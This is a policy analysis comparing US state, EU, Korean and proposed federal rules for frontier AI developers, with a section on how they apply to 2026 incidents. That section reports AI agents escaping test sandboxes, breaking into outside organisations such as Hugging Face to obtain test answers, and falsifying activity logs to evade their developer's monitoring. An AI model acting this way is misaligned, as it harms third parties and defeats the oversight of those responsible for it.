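New York and Illinois have both copied most of SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. Both use California's thresholds of 10^26 operations for compute and $500 million for revenue, as well as its definition of catastrophic risk. But the two states chose different kinds of regulator and set much shorter deadlines for reporting incidents, and Illinois added an annual audit.

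### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the original with text based on California's law.

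Some summaries of New York's law still give figures that are not in the amended text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law covers only models with more than $100 million in compute costs and sets its casualty threshold at 100 people. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) has no cost test, and its threshold is more than 50 people, the same as California's.

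The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in New York. Unlike any agency in California, it has general power to write rules implementing the act. It probably can't change the thresholds, which are in the statute, but it could answer questions that SB 53 leaves open, such as what "control" of an affiliate means or whether compute spent on synthetic data counts. Californian courts wouldn't have to follow its answers, but companies might follow them anyway because the two laws have nearly the same wording. The office can also require companies to send it their safety frameworks or to disclose more after an incident.

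California and New York require frameworks that cover the same subjects, but California asks a company to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two frameworks identical, but a company that wrote one vague sentence about outside testing would have a harder time defending it in New York.

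A large frontier developer also can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The company renews it every two years and pays a share of the office's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the act gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete statement.

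The office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed, and Illinois has the same rule. California has no such list, and the European Commission does not appear to have published its list of systemic-risk models. The state lists will name companies rather than models, and their completeness will depend on companies recognising that the law covers them.

New York's act does not protect whistleblowers, so employees there must rely on general employment law. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they conduct academic research.

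### Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's act on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the act, and companies send incident reports to the state's Attorney General as well.

In Illinois, the disclosure statement, which companies renew every year, and the rules on transparency reports, incidents and whistleblowers apply from 1 January 2027. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require large frontier developers to publish a framework until 1 January 2028, but most will already have published one because California has required it since January 2026.

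The main addition is an annual independent audit, which a company must commission from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company can require that they stay on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

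The auditor checks compliance only with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so a company could pass its audit after failing to report an incident, unless the failure also broke its own framework. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. If a company promises very little in its framework, it can keep those promises, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

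Finding auditors may be difficult. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

Illinois also gives whistleblowers more options than California does. Covered employees can report to the agency that administers the act, whereas California's equivalent agency is not a listed recipient for protected reports. The act amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. An engineer outside the safety team would therefore be protected for reporting that the company had broken its framework.

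Latham & Watkins describes the thresholds in the three states as "materially identical", but the states differ slightly in who counts as a frontier developer. California and New York include anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company keeps that status permanently. Illinois refers to a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" one. A company that stopped training frontier models years ago could argue that Illinois no longer covers it, even if it still sells the old model there.

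### Four developers

Suppose four companies have each trained one general-purpose model and sell it in the EU and in all three states in 2027. None has persuaded the Commission to exempt its model.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue in 2026 | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | $10 billion | Systemic-risk model, by presumption | Large frontier developer |
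| B | 4 × 10^25 | $10 billion | Systemic-risk model, by presumption | Not covered |
| C | 3 × 10^26 | $50 million | Systemic-risk model, by presumption | Frontier developer, lighter tier |
| D | 5 × 10^24 | Any amount | Ordinary model, unless the Commission designates it | Not covered |

Company A is the kind of developer all four laws target. It trained its model with 20 times the EU's compute threshold and twice the states' threshold, and its revenue puts it in each state's upper tier. It must deal with four regulators, but it can use much of the same paperwork for all three states.

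Company B is as rich as A, and its model used four times the EU's compute threshold. In the EU, B has to assess and reduce systemic risks unless it can show its model has fallen far enough behind the leaders. In the three states, B has no duties under these laws, despite its revenue. If B later adds 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and B goes straight from having no duties there to being a large frontier developer.

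Company C has used more compute than A but has little revenue. The EU doesn't use revenue to classify developers, so C has the same legal duties as A there, though it may be able to use the Code of Practice's simplified options for smaller companies. In the three states, C has only the lighter tier's duties, so it doesn't need a framework or, in Illinois, an audit. New York and Illinois follow California in limiting these civil penalties to large frontier developers, so C's duties are also harder to enforce.

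If C's revenue for 2027 exceeds $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. It needs a framework in all three states that day, and the Illinois audit requirement starts 90 days later, on 31 March.

Company D has found a more efficient training method. Its model rivals the best ones and has millions of users, but took only half the compute needed to trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can designate the model, but until it does, D has only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider. None of the state laws covers D. No state official can designate a company, and it isn't clear that New York's power to write rules includes adding a category of developer that the statute leaves out.

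The state laws therefore give C some duties and B none, though B has 200 times C's revenue. Basing duties on compute is reasonable if more compute means more danger, but it is harder to defend for D, whose model may be more capable than C's.

### What A has to do in each place

All four laws regulate A, but they impose different duties. The table compares A's main duties once Illinois's rules are fully in force in 2028. Much of the EU column comes from the voluntary Code of Practice.

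| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the risk assessment | Regulator gets a full report; public gets a summary if necessary | Public gets a summary | Public gets a summary | Public gets a summary |
| Duty to reduce risk | Yes, in the Act itself | Follow own published framework | Follow own published framework | Follow own published framework |
| Outside check | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit of the company's compliance |
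| Internal use | Part of the risk assessment for covered models | Summaries to the state, normally every three months | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

#### Disclosure

In the EU, A gives the regulator far more than it gives the public. The states depend more on publication. Customers, journalists and rival companies can read A's framework and transparency reports, but state regulators don't automatically receive the underlying assessments. Mistakes in A's testing are therefore easier for an expert at the AI Office to find, while a journalist in California is better placed to notice that A has weakened its promises.

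#### Mitigation

Suppose A's tests show that its new model could guide a beginner through most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. A wrote in its framework that in this case it would "consider additional safeguards". A holds a meeting, decides the safeguards would annoy customers, and releases the model without them.

In the three states, A has arguably followed its framework. Having to summarise the assessment and its results honestly would embarrass A, but the laws set no level of risk at which it has to stop. An Illinois auditor might well record that A complied, though New York's office could object that the framework wasn't detailed enough. In the EU, Article 55 requires A to mitigate systemic risks regardless of what its framework says, so the Commission could find that holding a meeting didn't meet that requirement.

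The difference gets smaller if A writes a strict framework, or if the Commission is reluctant to overrule A's judgement.

#### Outside checks

The EU's outside evaluator tests the model, for example by trying to get it to write malware, and could discover that a test A used was too easy. Illinois's auditor checks the company's records to see whether it did what it promised, and could discover that A skipped a test. A company selling in both the EU and Illinois will eventually need both an evaluator and an auditor. California and New York require neither.

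#### Internal use

The three state laws are clearer than EU law about models that A uses only inside the company. They require A to send summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risk from that use, even if it never releases the model, but they don't require the full assessments. In the EU, the model must first fall within the Act, and a model that A uses purely for research may not.

#### Incidents

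If A learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 of facts that make a critical safety incident likely, it must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday. California's deadline would be 19 January if A counted that Monday as the day of discovery. A will probably send all three states the same report on Thursday, so the New York and Illinois deadlines in effect shorten California's for companies that operate in all three.

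The EU's deadlines look longer, but the Code covers more incidents. If thieves copy A's parameters and nobody gets hurt, A has five days to report the theft to the AI Office. The state definitions cover theft of parameters only if it results in death or bodily injury, so A might not have to report this theft to any of the three states.

### South Korea's compute class

South Korea also has a class based on training compute. Article 32 of its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to AI *systems* whose cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by presidential decree. The operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. A and C would meet this compute test, but B and D would not. The duty to mitigate resembles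 the EU's, though the threshold is the same as California's.

### Whether federal law may displace the state laws

Congress can pass a statute that overrides, or "preempts", state laws on the same subject. A president can't do this by order alone, so the Trump administration's attempts have depended on persuading courts, putting pressure on state budgets or getting Congress to act.

In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The task force can block a state law only by convincing a judge that the law conflicts with the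 Constitution or an existing federal law.

No court had ruled on that kind of argument by late November 2026. The best opportunity for a ruling came when Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a broader law than the three frontier statutes. Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one in May, before any court reached a decision. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has argued that the president has no such authority either.

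EPIC is right about the order itself, but a lawsuit can have an effect even if no court rules on it, because a state may weaken its law to avoid a judgment. Colorado's retreat is consistent with this.

#### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace all three state frontier laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress shouldn't pass it in that form. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

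In July the two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a system that is stricter than any of the state laws for the biggest companies. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers partly by what they spend:

- A *large* developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, counting affiliates and the previous 36 months. It needs a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and an annual audit.
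- A *very large* developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. A federally licensed private body would also assess continuously whether its safeguards were good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

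Under this bill, A would be a very large developer if it had spent $10 billion on AI in three years. C could move into the large tier despite its low revenue, since a company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations may well spend $1 billion in three years. However, C's $50 million in annual revenue is right at the threshold. B and D would remain outside the law. The new Under Secretary of Commerce who would write the rules could raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

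Section 9 would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the bar appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new". It would probably also stop California from extending these duties to B by lowering its threshold to 10^25 operations, as AB 1 proposes. B would then be free of both federal and state rules on these subjects.

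Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three areas, so California's and Illinois's rules on it have a good chance of surviving. That matters because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, a gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

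#### The arguments

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks "don't stop at state lines". A model trained in California can cause harm in Ohio, and Ohio's voters have no say over California's rules. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor from Indiana, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". A federal agency could also see classified intelligence and would have a stronger claim to stop a dangerous model nationwide.

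When he signed Illinois's law, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. If Congress preempts the state laws and the federal regulator then does little, the states can't fill the gap with their own rules. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and enforce the federal rules, though they couldn't make those rules stricter.

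The complaint that these laws form a patchwork is weak against those enacted so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, and Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. The complaint would be stronger if California passed AB 1 and other states adopted different requirements.

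The FRONTIER Act's narrower wording won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now supports the bill because it leaves in place state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

#### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee during the elections, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Trump can veto a bill he considers too strict, and Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majorities required to override him.

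On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would override only those state laws that protect people less than it does. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, New York and Illinois could keep theirs, but California's 15-day deadline would be too long. California could also adopt AB 1's lower compute threshold.

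A federal floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Illinois might require audits of every large developer's framework but not its incident reporting, while a federal law might require audits of both but for fewer companies. Somebody would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and companies would have good reason to litigate that question.

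## Enforcement, and the AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test

The European Commission can question a provider, test its model, order the model off the market and fine the company. California can sue under SB 53 for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Both legal regimes faced the same test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By early December the Commission was questioning both companies and reportedly preparing formal investigations. In California, a state official had said that the best-known intrusion didn't meet the threshold for a report.

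### The EU's powers, from questions to fines

The Commission has held its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The mildest is the power to request documents or information. Article 101, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to answer or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is an offence whether or not the model is dangerous.

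The next step is to evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the European Commission demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. That can include the parameters, the source code and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't use the logs to learn the test questions and train its model to pass.

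The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so this could rule out some of the best candidates.

After questions and tests come orders to act. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require a provider to do three things:

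- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the documentation and copyright duties and the duty to appoint an EU representative
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't carry them out. The first item doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties, so the Commission can't use it to order a better risk assessment when a provider's looks careless. It must either evaluate the model and then order new safeguards, or fine the provider for breaching Article 55. Oddly, the Commission can order a model's withdrawal without evaluating it first, subject only to the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably still expect strong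 evidence.

The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding. If a provider appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping the model off the market.

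The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30% of that turnover.

To impose a fine, the Commission goes through these steps:

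1. It opens proceedings. It can send requests and evaluate models before this, so opening proceedings isn't the start of an investigation in the ordinary sense.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings.
3. The provider gets access to the Commission's file and at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
4. The Commission adopts a decision or closes the case, which it can later reopen, for example if the provider gave it misleading information.

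The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if it continued over time, from its end. Each request for information restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Office's staff

The Commission already had exclusive power over general-purpose models before the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. The Omnibus extended the AI Office's control over AI *systems*, the products built on those models. According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the office has exclusive competence over a system if one company developed both the system and the model, and now also if their providers belong to the same corporate group.

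If one subsidiary of a group trains a model and another sells an AI agent built on it, the AI Office supervises both the model and the agent. The group therefore can't escape the office's supervision of the agent by splitting the work. The office also supervises companies in the group that use the agent, but outside customers that use it still answer to their national authorities. There are exceptions for some sectors with their own supervisors and for systems used by EU institutions. The Commission also gains the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

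All this gives the office more work, and the recitals call for enough permanent, technically expert staff to do it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a figure of 40 for everyone in the office who works on AI safety.

If 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk models, as the drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed, 36 people is between two and seven per provider. That's enough to read a company's Model Report carefully, but it doesn't seem enough to test every major release as well. The office can bring in experts, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

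### California's penalty

SB 53 has one penalty provision. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Attorney General can bring a civil action against a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own framework.

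The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. SB 53 doesn't authorise anyone to test a model, order safeguards or stop a release.

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maxima are far apart:

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation |
| For this company | $600 million | $1 million per violation |
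| Share of turnover | 3% | 0.005% per violation |

California would have to prove 600 violations to reach the EU's figure. Its law doesn't define how to count violations, so the Attorney General might argue that each day of a continuing failure is a separate one. Even then, a year-long failure would cost at most $365 million. A court might well treat the whole failure as a single violation.

Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the gap in practice is probably smaller than the table shows. Still, this company turns over $1 million in about 26 minutes. A company of that size will obey SB 53 because of its reputation, its lawyers and the prospect of stricter laws, and hardly at all because of the penalty.

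### What the agents did

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. Nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company. They apparently did so to get the answers to the test.

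The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own before OpenAI made the connection.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some falsified parts of their activity logs. Those details come from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which investigated with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The two organisations also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, which a regulator would want to know first.

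Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its agents. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website.

### The EU's questions and the planned investigations

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies about the incidents on 31 July, two days before its powers began. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, but Mätzler doesn't connect these requests with the incidents.

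*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent formal requests about the incidents in the autumn because it found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily insufficient. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting that the Commission had called to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the panel that the first requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

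According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. Its sources were unnamed, and the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, no proceedings were public. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

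In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders, to ensure full enforcement of the rules on frontier AI. According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of further steps, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about compute and test results. The incidents support the case for verification, since the public knows about the activity logs only because OpenAI chose to admit outside investigators.

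### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents whether the Act applies as the central question in the case. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

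The plain wording of Article 2(8) supports the lawyers, since it names testing. They could also argue that the Act is meant to make companies find out whether their models can hack, and that a company risking a fine whenever such a test goes wrong may run fewer or easier tests.

The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from *developing* a model as well as from selling or using it, and to Article 52, which can require a provider to notify the Commission before training starts. Both rules would lose much of their purpose if the Act ignored what happens before release. A company could reply that Article 55's reference to development would still apply to released models, which providers often continue to develop, and that notifying the Commission about a model is a much smaller burden than meeting safety duties for it.

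The Commission may not have to answer the hardest version of this question. One of the models tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan's July article calls OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when it ran the tests, the exemption for testing before a model goes on the market would not cover them. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the version it tested was a different model. But the unreleased model was more capable, and OpenAI could argue that this model did most of the damage.

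Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains subject to the Act. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This definition fits the escape poorly because, although the escape reached Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI intended to keep its test inside the laboratory.

On balance, the Commission has a good case if it can tie an incident to a released model, but a doubtful one otherwise. A narrow reading of the exemption would suit the Act's purpose better, because an unreleased model can do as much harm to the company it breaks into.

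The providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the intrusion at Hugging Face. A company could object to a fine for conduct before that date. The Commission could more easily defend a fine for conduct that continued afterward, such as leaving a faulty risk assessment in place, or for a misleading answer to one of its requests.

### Why California's law didn't require a report

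SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". The definition in AGORA's copy of the statute has four clauses:

1. *Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.* Nobody has reported any injury from the intrusion, so this clause doesn't apply, whatever the agents reached.
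2. *A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.* The agents' conduct looks very much like what the Legislature had in mind, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and no reported harm comes close.
3. *The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.* OpenAI plainly lost control. Again, nobody was hurt.
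4. *A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.* This clause doesn't require any harm. It does require that the deception happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause leaves much room for argument. If some agents falsified their activity logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, they deceived their developer in the ordinary sense.

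The law's exclusion is narrower than KQED reports. KQED says it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but "this behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI could answer that the test invited some deception, because a model told to hack with its filters off is likely to try every available trick.

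OpenAI would have a better defence on catastrophic risk. It could argue that the models behaved this way only because it had removed safeguards that customers' versions keep. But hundreds of agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, nobody at OpenAI stopped them, and the same thing could plausibly happen to a hospital.

Snow was therefore right about the three clauses that require harm, but his conclusion is weaker on deception. He also spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August. The office later told Mission Local, correctly, that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, but that statement doesn't address the activity logs.

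The statute is also narrower than its supporters had suggested. In a California State Senate press release, Scott Wiener, the law's author, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. Under the statute, companies have to report these only if they involve injury, catastrophic harm or a kind of deception the law covers.

The public wouldn't have learned much from a report in any case. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, once a year from January 2027. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself, but the office doesn't have to review those.

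Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to explain how the company manages the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. If OpenAI promised safeguards in its framework and didn't apply them, it broke the law even if it didn't have to report the hack.

### Wiener's view and the replies

When the news broke in July, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but didn't consider the work finished. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that Newsom's 2024 veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, had been a mistake and that the bill would have covered the incident.

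Wiener is probably right about the reporting duty. Under SB 1047, a model caused a safety incident if it acted autonomously, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even without injury. OpenAI could have made the same argument about switched-off filters, but its overall position would have been weaker.

It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and an obligation to take further measures against loss of control. An annual audit might have found that OpenAI's test environment was too weak, but it could have missed a flaw that OpenAI's own engineers didn't know about.

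Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly review SB 53 requires covers who counts as a frontier or large frontier developer and which models count as frontier models. It doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to take that up separately.

Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom against SB 1047, said they didn't regret doing so. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level. OpenAI's leaders also opposed SB 1047, but since the hack they have called for a stronger SB 53.

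Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that nobody could tell whether any company was complying with SB 53. She has since proposed AB 1, which would tighten that law.

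## Whether training compute is the right test, and how thresholds are updated

AB 1 would lower California's compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Researchers advising the European Commission have recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 FLOP to 10^26. If both changes were adopted, the EU and California would swap thresholds. The two sides disagree about the threshold's purpose more than the facts, and training compute serves one of those purposes much better than the other.

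### The case for compute

The argument for a compute threshold has four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.
2. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before releasing it, or even before training it.
3. Compute is cheap to measure.
4. Large training runs are expensive, so a threshold spares small firms.

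If all four hold, a regulator can use compute to pick out the few models that deserve close attention. Erben and colleagues make roughly this case in their 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would use a threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than track a fixed level of capability.

Language models trained with more compute are better at predicting the next token, according to data on 231 models. Compute also predicts a model's average score over many benchmarks, though less closely. It doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do at one task. This is a problem for a safety law because many of the dangers lawmakers worry about come from a model's ability to do a single task, such as finding out why an experiment with a virus failed.

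In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school maths problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. Small models like this one still lacked larger models' flexibility across subjects.

To test how closely benchmark performance tracks training compute, Epoch AI estimated the compute of several models from their benchmark scores alone. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with 4.6 times its actual compute. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which would put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Compute can therefore separate a leading model from one that is far behind, but it can't rank two models trained with similar amounts of compute.

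A developer can predict a model's training compute before training begins, but can predict much less about its capabilities. Erben and colleagues estimate that, one to three weeks before the main training run begins, a developer can be sure the model will cross the threshold. A regulator notified at that point learns little more than that a large model is coming, because there is nothing to test yet.

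Training compute is easy to measure, since any serious developer already tracks the compute it pays for. For 23 models with enough published data, the two standard ways of estimating training compute differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which rarely matters when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The harder disputes are about which operations to count.

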